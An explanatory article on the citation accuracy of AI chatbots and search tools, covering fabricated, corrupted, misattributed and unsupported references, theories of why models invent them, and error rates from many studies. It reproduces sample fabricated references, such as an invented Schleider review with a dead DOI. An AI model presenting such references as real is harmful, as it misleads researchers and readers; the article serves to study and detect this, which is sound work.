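# Citation accuracy of AI search engines and fabricated academic references

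## What makes a citation by an AI system accurate?

Citation accuracy is the extent to which the sources an AI system cites exist, are cited with the right details and support the text beside them. These citations may be a list of references at the end of a chatbot's literature review or links within a search tool's answer about the news. Librarians, doctors, journalists and computer scientists have been measuring citation accuracy since soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and they report error rates from under 1 per cent to over 90 per cent. The rates vary partly because systems differ in accuracy and partly because researchers check different things and call all of them citation errors.

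Every such product uses a large language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. A chatbot is a language model with a conversational interface. An AI search tool, such as ChatGPT with search, Perplexity or Google's AI Overviews, searches the web and writes an answer with links to sources. A deep research tool runs many such searches over several minutes and writes a long report with citations.

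### Two ways of producing a citation

A language model can write a reference from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. When a user asks for papers on a subject, it generates the authors, title, journal and page numbers the way it generates any other text, by predicting one likely piece after another. The result is often correct for a famous paper whose details recur throughout the training text, but for an obscure one it can be a correctly formatted reference to a paper that does not exist.

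The other way is retrieval. Software turns the question into search queries, a search engine returns pages, and the software adds text from those pages to the model's input. The model then writes an answer with links to some of them. These links usually lead to real pages, but a link may lead to the wrong page or to one whose contents do not match the sentence beside it.

AI models can still rely on their training when they write references, even with search available. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for the bibliographic details of 931 papers. Each model had its maker's search tool on and composed the references itself, from a prompt that contained little more than a title and an author's name. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers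 from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers, and Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models depend heavily on their training even when they can search. The drop may also be partly because very new papers are harder for a search engine to find, which is how Rao and Callison-Burch explain the gap between 2025 and 2026 papers on AI.

### Four tests

An accurate citation must first refer to a publication that exists. A reference is fabricated if its title matches no existing publication. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 faulty references that the AI-detection company GPTZero had found in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One cites an article on avatars in virtual environments by "John Smith and Jane Doe". The journal it names is real, but the cited volume contains no such article.

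A corrupted reference points to a real publication but gives the wrong authors, year, journal or DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code that should lead to the publication's page). Naddaf and Quill (2026) describe an example in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a *Nature* feature. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found a corrupted reference to his own work in a dentistry paper. The title resembled that of a preprint, a paper he had posted online in 2021 without formal publication. The reference listed *Nature* as the journal, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint. A co-author of the dentistry paper said that the faulty version came from a language model's suggestion. People made errors of this kind long before chatbots, so a corrupted reference is weak evidence about who or what wrote it.

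Many bad references are partly real, so researchers need a rule for separating corrupted references from fabricated ones. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, treated a work as real if they could find a publication that matched, or nearly matched, on both title and authors. They counted any other mistake, even a wrong journal name, as an error in a real reference. One reference in Ansari's sample cites MuSR, a real paper on reasoning in language models, but omits two authors, adds an outsider and names the wrong conference. Walters and Wilder's rule would make it a corrupted reference. Another names nine engineers who did publish a paper together in 2020, but the title is not that paper's, so the same rule would make it fabricated. Ansari classes both as "partial attribute corruption", so his counts do not convert directly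 into Walters and Wilder's.

The third test is whether the content came from the credited source. If it came from another source, the citation is a misattribution. Suppose a search tool repeats a paragraph from a regional newspaper and credits a national paper that covered the same event. The national paper's article exists, the link works, and the article may well confirm the facts, but the paragraph came from the regional paper. This test has a clear answer only for content with a traceable origin, such as a quotation or an exclusive story. A general statement that a model writes from its training often has no single source.

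The last requirement is support. A citation is unsupported if it points to a real source that does not back up the claim attached to it. If a chatbot writes that a drug prevents strokes in people over 75 and cites a trial that enrolled nobody over 65, a reader who clicks the link will find a real paper in a real journal and can discover the problem only by reading it. Most questions about whether a source exists and whether its details are correct can be answered with bibliographic databases, but checking support requires a person or another model to compare the source with the claim.

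### An invented reference, part by part

Naddaf and Quill analyzed one reference that an AI system generated in a 2025 study. The reference is about single-session interventions, which are mental-health treatments that consist of one session.

| Part | In the reference | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Schleider, J. L., Abel, M. R., & Weisz, J. R. | Real researchers who have published together |
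| Title | Single-session interventions for mental health: Current status and future directions | Matches no publication, but close to Schleider's real subject |
| Journal, volume, year | *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*, 18, 2022 | Real journal, and the volume fits the year |
| Pages | 351–378 | Plausible range, but no article occupies it |
| DOI | 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012 | Opens like the journal's real DOIs and leads to no publication |

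A reader can check a citation as *Nature*'s reporters did in their manual checks, by looking up the DOI, then searching the web, then searching the journal's archive.

A DOI has two parts separated by a slash. According to Dublin Core's *Digital Object Identifier*, the registrant, here the publisher, receives the first part and chooses the second. The invented DOI will look familiar to anyone who has seen a few of this journal's DOIs. The resemblance isn't evidence that the publication exists, because under the rules in the DOI Foundation's *Numbering*, nobody should infer anything about a publication from the characters in its DOI. The test is where the DOI leads, and this one leads to no publication.

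A dead DOI does not prove that a reference is fabricated, because real references often have bad DOIs too. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health, and the DOI was the detail most often wrong in the genuine references. A working DOI does not prove that a reference is real, since 21 of the 33 DOIs that GPT-4o attached to fabricated references opened real articles on unrelated topics.

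A web search for the title is likely to bring up articles with similar titles. For example, Schleider's *Curriculum Vitae* (2026) lists a 2020 article, "Future directions in single-session youth mental health interventions", with different co-authors and a different journal. A hurried reader might accept it as a close enough match.

Checking the journal's archive settles whether the article exists. The contents list in Annual Review of Clinical Psychology's *Volume 18, 2022* (2022) has no article with this title, and the cited pages, 351 to 378, overlap two other articles, one on recurrent depression (pages 329 to 357) and the next on suicide among African American adolescents (pages 359 to 385).

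Schleider's publication list also suggests that the 2022 review was invented. It includes papers with Abel and Weisz from 2015 and 2019, but none with the pair from 2022. It also includes a real review of single-session interventions in the same journal, published in 2025 with seven other co-authors. An expert who half remembered that review could easily have accepted the invented one.

### What researchers count

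Researchers who agree on what counts as a failure can still report very different percentages, depending on what they divide by. Suppose a search tool answers ten questions. The answers contain 80 statements and 100 citations, because 20 of the statements have two citations and the rest have one. Ten of the citations (10%) do not support their statements. Four of those ten appear beside a second citation that does, so only six statements (7.5%) lack support. The ten bad citations are in five of the answers (50%).

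The failure rate is then 10 per cent of references, 7.5 per cent of statements or 50 per cent of answers. If the user pastes all ten answers into one paper, it is 100 per cent of papers. Studies of AI search tools often report results both by reference and by statement, as citation precision (the share of citations that support their statement) and citation recall (the share of statements that their cited sources fully support).

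Published figures also differ in what they count. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of papers indexed in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The audit found that about one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, or 36 in every 10,000, cited a paper that did not exist. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, apparently describing the same audit, reports 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the same weeks. The two figures agree if affected papers contain about 1.6 fabricated references on average. Neither figure is the share of all references that are fabricated, which would be much smaller because a biomedical paper commonly cites dozens of works.

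A system usually looks more accurate when each field of a reference is scored separately than when the whole reference must be correct. Rao and Callison-Burch scored up to nine fields per reference, such as author, title and year, and found 83.6 per cent of the fields correct, but only 50.9 per cent of the references were correct throughout. The errors cluster in the same references. If they were independent, only roughly 24 per cent of references would be entirely correct (0.836 to the eighth power, with about eight scored fields per reference). Sometimes a model supplies the wrong paper altogether, so the author, title and venue are all wrong.

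The denominator can also change partway through a study. Linardon and colleagues checked 176 references and found that 35 (19.9 per cent) were fabricated. Of the 141 real references, 64 (45.4 per cent) contained errors. The two percentages cannot be added, because the second excludes the fabricated references. Out of all 176, 99 (56 per cent) were fabricated or contained errors. The abstract gives this share as "nearly two-thirds", which fits only if 77 of the real references contained errors. The discussion section uses 77 for that number, but in the results 77 is the number of real references without errors.

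Studies define "citation" differently. Walters and Wilder mean an entry in the list at the end of a paper, counted once however many times the text refers to it. In research on AI search tools, a citation is generally a link attached to a particular statement, so one web page can account for several citations.

### What each kind of study can detect

No common research design covers all four tests. Walters and Wilder, like Linardon and colleagues, asked a chatbot for scholarly references and looked each one up. This method can detect fabricated and corrupted references, but researchers who use it do not usually read the works to check whether they support the text. Walters and Wilder did note that every cited work was at least broadly relevant to its paper's topic, which is a much weaker standard than support.

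Audits of published papers usually start with software that flags references it cannot find in databases. Some of these are fabricated, and others are real but badly formatted or missing from the databases, so someone has to sort them by hand. This method does not catch correct-looking references to sources that the paper misrepresents, as Ansari acknowledges of his own sample. Auditors also usually cannot prove that a chatbot introduced an error. Because audits cover only the references that authors, reviewers and editors let through, the error rates they find are a poor guide to how often chatbots make up references.

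Tests using news articles can detect misattribution. If researchers give a search tool a passage from a known article and ask where it came from, they can immediately spot a wrong publisher or a dead link. But this task is narrow and reveals little about whether the tool's ordinary answers match their sources. Journalists who review answers to everyday news questions can check both whether the source is correctly identified and whether it supports the answer, though they rely more on their own judgement.

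To find unsupported citations in general or medical answers, researchers compare each statement with the page cited for it. This check can miss misattribution, because a page that confirms a statement passes even if the statement came from somewhere else. It can also miss a corrupted reference if the link opens the right page.

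## Why do language models invent references?

A language model predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one of the more likely tokens.

This process works badly for references because their format is regular but their details are not. The training text contains millions of references that list author, year, title, journal, volume and pages in much the same order, so a model learns the layout thoroughly. But an article's page numbers can't be worked out from the rest of the reference, so a model can reproduce them only if they occurred often enough in training. If they didn't, the model still has to produce a next token. Published reference lists almost never say that page numbers are unknown, so the most likely continuation is a plausible pair of numbers.

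The invented review of single-session interventions had the DOI 10.1146/annurev-clinpsy-081219-102012. The opening, 10.1146, belongs to the publisher, and "annurev-clinpsy" recurs in the journal's other DOIs, so a model that has just written the journal's name can produce both with near certainty. The last twelve digits differ from article to article. Even for a real article, a model with a 90 per cent chance of getting each digit right would get all twelve right only 28 per cent of the time. A review that doesn't exist has no correct digits, so the model can only imitate those in other DOIs. Twelve digits allow a trillion combinations, so an invented set almost always leads nowhere. Where a publisher numbers its articles in sequence, an invented DOI is more likely to match another article, which may be why so many of the DOIs on the fabricated references in Linardon and colleagues' study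 led to real papers.

Language models get names and titles wrong by recombining parts of real references. Niimi (2025), in *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a nonexistent 2010 article, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". Its first two listed authors, Chitturi and Raghunathan, are real co-authors who wrote about the emotions that product design evokes. The journal is also real, and the title of a real 2005 paper begins with "RFM and CLV". Joe Shockman of the citation-checking company Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that he calls these "Frankenstein" citations.

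### The argument from statistics and grading

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers the best-known general explanation. Researchers use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood produced by a model. In a bibliographic example, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*, which he submitted at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. GPT-4o named the right university but gave the wrong title and year. A DeepSeek model placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's Llama placed it at MIT in 2007, each under a different wrong title.

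The argument starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, which rewards a model for giving each piece of text about the probability it has in the training data. The resulting base model tends to be calibrated, which means roughly that about 70 per cent of the statements it gives a 70 per cent probability are true.

The next premise is that producing correct statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Kalai and colleagues turn a language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They then imagine testing this judge on an even mixture of true statements and random errors, and prove that

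error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − calibration gap

A given paper has one correct DOI among a vast number of wrong strings, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is close to zero. The calibration gap is also small in a base model. A model that cannot tell the right DOI from a wrong one will therefore write wrong ones.

Whether a model can tell true statements from false ones depends on the kind of fact. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from other words, but a birthday has to be in the training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many birthdays are missing with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once,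 a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections, which matter for small collections of facts. In this example, its formula gives a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million birthday statements a minimum error rate of 18 per cent, but with one million statements the guaranteed minimum drops below 8 per cent.

This floor holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. Real training text does contain mistakes, and models sometimes repeat them. The PubMed audit that Retraction Watch described found more than 4,000 fabricated references, and a future model trained on the papers that contain them could reproduce some of them.

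After pretraining, developers train the model further to make it useful and, often, to make it hallucinate less. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded undermines the effort to reduce hallucination. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, the standard tests developers use to compare models, nine give no credit for declining to answer. Under that rule, a model with a 10 per cent chance of writing the right DOI scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and zero by declining, so guessing is always the better strategy. They propose that test instructions state a confidence threshold and a matching penalty for wrong answers. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, so guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 90 per cent.

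A DOI or a page range is as arbitrary as a birthday, so the argument applies almost directly to requests for the details of an obscure paper. It applies less well to an open request, such as one for five papers on a subject, because nothing in the theorem prevents a model from listing only papers so famous that their details recur throughout the training text. The grading argument helps to explain why models don't do this. A grader who wanted five references would see three sound ones and an admission that there are no more as an incomplete answer.

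*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper, notes that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, has no notion of truth beyond the source of the training text. Under that definition, a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, so a correct reference to a paper that Wikipedia never mentions would count as a hallucination. The earlier version also covers only text that a model generates without a prompt. Both limitations apply less to the 2025 paper, which adds prompts and abstention and sorts statements into valid and erroneous ones without tying validity to one corpus.

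The part of the argument about grading has weaker support than the statistical part. Kalai and colleagues derive it from the scoring rules and do not test whether a model trained under different rules invents less. Developers also optimise for much besides public benchmarks, and the paper does not show how much of the remaining error is due to grading.

### Famous papers and obscure ones

If rarity in the training text causes the errors, models should make fewer of them with highly cited papers. Niimi tested this by having GPT-4.1 recommend five recent papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. He looked up all 100 on Google Scholar and gave each reference 2 points if it was fully correct, 1 if the paper existed but some details were wrong, and 0 if the model had invented it. References with more than the median of 818 citations averaged 1.245 points, compared with 0.725 for those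 with fewer.

That comparison may be partly circular. Nineteen of the 100 papers did not exist and so had no citations, which probably put them all in the low-citation group. The 81 real papers provide better evidence. Among these, Niimi found a correlation of 0.75 between the logarithm of a paper's citation count and the similarity of the model's reference to the true one. For papers with more than about 1,000 citations, the model reproduced the details almost word for word.

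Niimi's study is small and covers one model in one field. It uses citation counts as a proxy for how often each reference occurs in OpenAI's training data, which Niimi could not see. His prompt also demanded structured output with no explanation, so the model could leave a field blank but had no natural way to indicate that it had no suitable paper to cite.

Rao and Callison-Burch found the same gradient with newer models and a much larger sample, which included little-cited papers as well as highly cited and recent ones. The table gives the share of correct entries for some fields.

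| Field | Highly cited | Little cited | Recent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| Journal or conference | 97.4% | 88.0% | 67.0% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| All nine fields | 92.7% | 82.0% | 65.0% |

Accuracy on pages and DOIs was 17 to 18 percentage points lower for little-cited papers than for highly cited ones, but accuracy on years and journals was only about 10 points lower. This roughly fits the causal account, because a model can often infer a likely journal from a paper's subject but cannot infer its page numbers. Issue numbers fit less well, because they were among the least accurate fields even for highly cited papers and were hardly less accurate for little-cited ones. As with the very new papers, some of the drop may come from search rather than memory.

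### Asking who wrote it

Questioning a model might reveal that a paper was not in its training data. *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, including Kalai, 2023) borrowed an idea from police interviews, where detectives question witnesses separately and compare their accounts.

They had six models each list five titles on each of 200 computer-science topics, for 1,000 titles per model. They counted a title as real if a Bing search for its exact wording returned anything. Four computer scientists checked 100 of these labels by hand, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, the models invented between 47 and 77 per cent of the titles, but all six models date from 2023 or earlier.

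Agrawal and colleagues then asked each model, in three separate sessions, who had written each work, and had the same model rate how much the lists of names overlapped. For comparison, they also asked directly, ten times and in three different wordings, whether the reference existed. In one example, the model said directly that "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" existed, but when asked who wrote it, named three entirely different groups of people.

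Models tended to name the same authors each time for real works and different ones for invented works. On GPT-4, a randomly chosen real title got more consistent answers to the author questions than a randomly chosen invented one about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.878), where chance would give 50. The best direct question did about as well on GPT-4 (0.887), but the author questions were more accurate on ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining both kinds of question worked best on every model, though no method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models.

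The check fails when an invented title resembles a famous one. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The check also fails when a model can produce a real title but can't name its authors, which makes the title look invented. Agrawal and colleagues call their methods only partly reliable and too expensive for practical use.

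If a model's own answers can help identify many of the references it invented, then the model contains information about which references are doubtful, but ordinary text generation does not use it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that part of the problem lies in how models generate text, so developers may be able to reduce it without changing what the models learn.

### Why search leaves errors behind

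Retrieval addresses the cause directly by giving the model the facts it lacks. Errors can still occur in an AI search tool when the software fetches pages and when the model writes the answer and attaches the links.

The search may return the wrong record. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, models gave the preprint of a paper that had since appeared at a conference, or swapped *Journal of Clinical Oncology* for its sister journal *JCO Oncology Practice*. Consulting more sources did not solve this. For recent papers, GPT-5 typically drew on more than 60 sources per reference and got 56.9 per cent of fields right. Gemini 3 Flash got 83.4 per cent right on the same papers, though it typically consulted only about eight sources per reference across the whole test. The companies' search systems differ in many other ways, so the number of sources is only one possible reason for the gap.

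A model may also fill in details from memory. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 papers, all but one of them highly cited, and still got 85.1 per cent of the fields right. Even when a model does search, the retrieved text may give a paper's title and authors but not its page numbers or DOI. The model then has to leave those fields blank or fill them in from memory.

Errors in links can arise separately from errors in the text. In some systems, the model writes the whole answer first, and software then looks for pages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, point out that such a citation cannot show where the answer came from. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing with retrieved text.) They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the model also relied on the document to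 produce the statement.

Suppose a tool answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany, a fact that any model learns in training, and cites a retrieved page that confirms it. The citation is correct, but it may not be faithful, because the model may have produced the answer from memory rather than from the page. That does the reader no harm in this case. But a system that looks for a page to match an answer it already has could also cite a page praising Berlin's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin", which would be an unsupported citation. When the remembered answer is outdated or wrong, the link makes it seem more credible than it is.

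To find out how often this happens, Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, Cohere's model for answering from retrieved documents. It first drafts an answer without citations and then produces a version with them. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five Wikipedia passages, and recorded which passages it cited for which words. They then took a cited phrase such as "Emperor penguin" (usually two to four tokens long), pasted it without context onto the end of another passage, and asked again. A system that cites what it has relied on should ignore the pasted phrase.

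When the model repeated the original phrase in its new answer, it cited the doctored passage 12 per cent of the time if the passage had been chosen at random. The rate was 57 per cent if the model had classed the passage as relevant but not cited it before, and 55 per cent if it had cited the passage for something else.

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as a lack of faithfulness in up to 57 per cent of citations, but that summary is easy to misread. The figure is the share of planted phrases that led to a citation under the most favourable conditions, and ordinary answers contain no planted phrases. Adding the phrase may also have made an already relevant passage reasonable to cite. The 12 per cent for random passages is harder to explain this way, though it comes from one model, now more than two years old. The researchers also acknowledge that the test assumes adding the phrase does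 not change how the model arrives at its answer.

### Are invented references inherent in language models?

David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who both study research ethics, write in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026) that the problem is unlikely to disappear completely because it is "inextricably linked to how LLMs operate". They give the same reason as the start of this section, that the models learn which words tend to occur together and predict sequences from that. They accept that checks on the output have lowered the rate of invented references for some tools.

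Kalai and colleagues respond to such claims by arguing that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers the questions in its database and says "I don't know" to anything else. This program never hallucinates, but it is nearly useless as a chatbot, so it refutes the strict claim of inevitability without showing that a broadly capable model can avoid errors. They also cite theoretical work, by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan among others, on a trade-off between breadth and avoiding errors. For broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

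For references, giving up some of that range may be acceptable. A reader who asks for ten papers is better off with six real ones than with six real and four invented ones, and a blank DOI does less harm than a false one. Current models with search already leave fields blank more often than they invent them. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 10.1 per cent of the fields were missing and 1.8 per cent were fabricated. Some of the missing fields came from 23 requests that produced no usable reference, and the test cannot show whether training or search explains the rest.

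Resnik and Hosseini's claim is therefore well supported if they mean that a model predicting text from memory will sometimes invent references. It is much weaker for a system that can look papers up and decline to give a reference when it finds nothing. Such a system still needs a reliable signal for when to decline, and the signals that Agrawal and colleagues tested were imperfect. A strict threshold on them would have removed most of the invented references, but also some real papers whose authors the model could not name.

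## How often do chatbots invent references when asked for scholarly sources?

Researchers have measured how often chatbots invent references by asking for sources and looking up each one. Without search, even the best-performing models of 2025 and 2026 usually fabricate a tenth or more of their references, and some small models fabricate nearly all of them. Fabrication becomes rare when a model can copy from real bibliographic records, but corrupted references remain common even with search on. Results also depend heavily on the prompt, so the same model can look reliable in one study and very unreliable in another.

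### The first experiments

Walters and Wilder set the pattern for later studies. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year writing courses at American universities, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They searched several databases for the 636 references in the 84 papers. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 per cent. Of the real references, 43 per cent of GPT-3.5's and 24 per cent of GPT-4's contained substantive errors. Real references with such errors made up 19 or 20 per cent of all references for both models, so GPT-4 did better only because it fabricated references less often.

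GPT-3.5 did much better in another study, which Linardon and colleagues summarise. Mugaanyi and colleagues (2024) had it write ten literature reviews and found that it fabricated 27.3 per cent of the references in the natural sciences and 23.4 per cent in the humanities.

Medical researchers also found that ChatGPT fabricated references. Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023) reported this in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, and Gravel and colleagues (2023) found it in ChatGPT's answers to medical questions. Chelli, Descamps and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard (now Gemini) to find the studies for 11 existing systematic reviews, which gather every study that meets stated criteria. The reviews were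 in orthopaedic surgery and related fields.

Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A reference to a real paper fails this test if it gives the wrong first author and year, so their hallucinated references include some that Walters and Wilder would have called real. Rao and Callison-Burch report that among the references that passed, more than 96 per cent of titles and journals were right, but only 16 to 20 per cent of DOIs were.

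Some search tools already had an advantage at this stage. Aljamaan and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, scored six systems on seven details of each reference. SciSpace and Elicit, two tools that search for research papers, made the fewest errors. Microsoft's Bing chatbot could also search the web, but it scored about as badly as ChatGPT 3.5.

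### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

Linardon and colleagues tested whether the rate of invented references varies by topic within one field. In June 2025 they told GPT-4o to act as an academic researcher and write a literature review of about 2,000 words with at least 20 peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the previous ten years. They do not state whether web search was on. They requested six reviews, each in a fresh session, with a general overview and a specialised review of digital treatments for each of three disorders. Major depressive disorder is well known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance) least of all. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

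They looked for each reference on Google Scholar, then in Google, Scopus, PubMed and the library catalogue WorldCat, and finally in the journal issue itself. The 35 fabricated and 64 corrupted references were spread unevenly across the six reviews, as the table shows.

| Disorder | Fabricated, general review | Fabricated, specialised review | Real and error-free, general | Real and error-free, specialised |
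|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 26 of 34 (76%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Binge eating | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Body dysmorphic | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 3 of 21 (14%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |

The last two columns leave out the fabricated references. Familiarity made the clearer difference. GPT-4o fabricated 6 per cent of its references on depression, 28 per cent on binge eating and 29 per cent on body dysmorphic disorder. Its real references on body dysmorphic disorder were also the least accurate, with only 10 of 34 free of errors. (The abstract says 20 of 34, but the detailed results show 10.)

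The effect of a narrower prompt is much less certain. Specialised reviews had more fabricated references overall, 24 per cent against 17 per cent, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The increase was significant only for binge eating disorder. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower prompt produced more accurate references, which Linardon and colleagues had not expected.

Each cell of the table comes from a single output. The statistical tests treat the references as independent, but references in the same review share a topic and were generated together, so one unusually bad output could distort a cell's result. The result for depression is the most reliable, because both reviews had low rates and it agrees with Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 reproduces highly cited papers better than obscure ones.

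### Large tests without search

In the largest automated test, reported in *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 fields of computer science, 10, 20 or 30 at a time. They used a program to search for each title in bibliographic databases and on the web, and counted a reference as invalid if the search found no title at least 90 per cent similar. Of roughly 332,000 references, 50.3 per cent were invalid. The researchers checked 400 of the invalid references by hand and agreed with the program on 392, so most of the invalid references are probably fabricated.

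The rates of invalid references ranged from 14.2 per cent for DeepSeek's V3.1 to 94.9 per cent for a small model from Tencent. OpenAI's GPT-5 came seventh, at 50.9 per cent. Rates also varied by field, from an average of 28.8 per cent in computational linguistics to 80.2 per cent in digital libraries. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a rate of 21.8 per cent overall but 97.2 per cent in digital libraries. The rate was 27.6 per cent for references dated 2000 and 98.8 per cent for those dated 2025, partly because little from 2025 could have been in these models' training data.

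Xu and colleagues used a prompt that would push any model towards fabrication. They required an exact number of references, told the model not to "return an empty array" and allowed no explanation or apology. They also asked for "realistic and credible references", which a model could satisfy by inventing them. The researchers rightly describe their rates as a controlled baseline rather than an estimate of what ordinary users see, so the ranking of models is more informative than the percentages.

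In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models in four fields, including structural engineering and biomedicine. The share of references he classed as hallucinated ranged from 11.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Every model did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. When he asked about the same topics without requesting sources, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal reference.

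Naser's figures probably overstate fabrication. His program gave each reference up to 60 points for its title, 20 for its authors and 20 for its year, and required 80 for a match. A reference with a real paper's exact title but the wrong authors and year gets 60 points, so it counts as hallucinated although it is only corrupted. Another model with web search checked 75 references that the program had rejected and found that eight were real.

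Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, compared models released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed a reference from each and asked the models to supply it, with a DOI or a PubMed number. None of the models could search the web. Software looked up each title the models gave in four databases, and people reviewed the possible matches.

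Across 24,518 responses, the models fabricated a reference in 55.4 per cent, got every detail right in 14.9 per cent and declined to answer in 1.7 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent named a real paper but got at least one detail wrong, or gave no DOI or PubMed number that led to it. Errors were most common in the author list. Among references with a working identifier, 97.1 per cent had the right journal and 95.8 per cent the right year, but only 51.7 per cent had the right authors. Typically the first author was correct and the rest were made up.

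Two models can therefore name real papers equally often but differ widely in how accurately they describe them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave a real paper with a working identifier about 77 per cent of the time. Opus 4.6 got every detail right in 54.6 per cent of its responses, the best result of any model, compared with 19.9 per cent for Sonnet 4.5.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2 per cent, largely because it declined 52.1 per cent of the requests. It fabricated 21.3 per cent of the references it did give. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and had a fabrication rate of 13.0 per cent. Someone who checks every reference may prefer Sonnet because it gives more real papers, but someone who checks none will end up with fewer fabricated references from Opus. At the other extreme, Mistral's small Ministral 3B fabricated 98.4 per cent and almost never declined.

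The passages in this test were harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was itself fabricated, and they had found it in an earlier audit of published papers. Those passages had no original paper to recover, so a model could only find some other real paper that happened to fit. This probably raised every model's fabrication rate. The models' new titles bore little resemblance to the fabricated ones in the published papers.

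### Chatbots on medical questions

Doctors have continued to run smaller tests, usually on the public version of ChatGPT. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used questions from the clinical guidelines of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of 2,736 references, 195 (7.1 per cent) were fabricated. Fewer than half were correct in all seven details, and only 8 per cent of the questions produced a list with no errors. An earlier test of ChatGPT-4o mini on the academy's hip-fracture guideline had found nearly the same rate of fabrication, 7.9 per cent, though the two studies used different prompts and browsing conditions.

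Later versions have not always looked better. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and xAI's Grok-4, which each supplied ten references on each of ten topics in neurocritical care. Two raters checked all 300 references, classed 85 (28.3 per cent) as fabricated and found errors in 80 of the 215 real ones (37 per cent).

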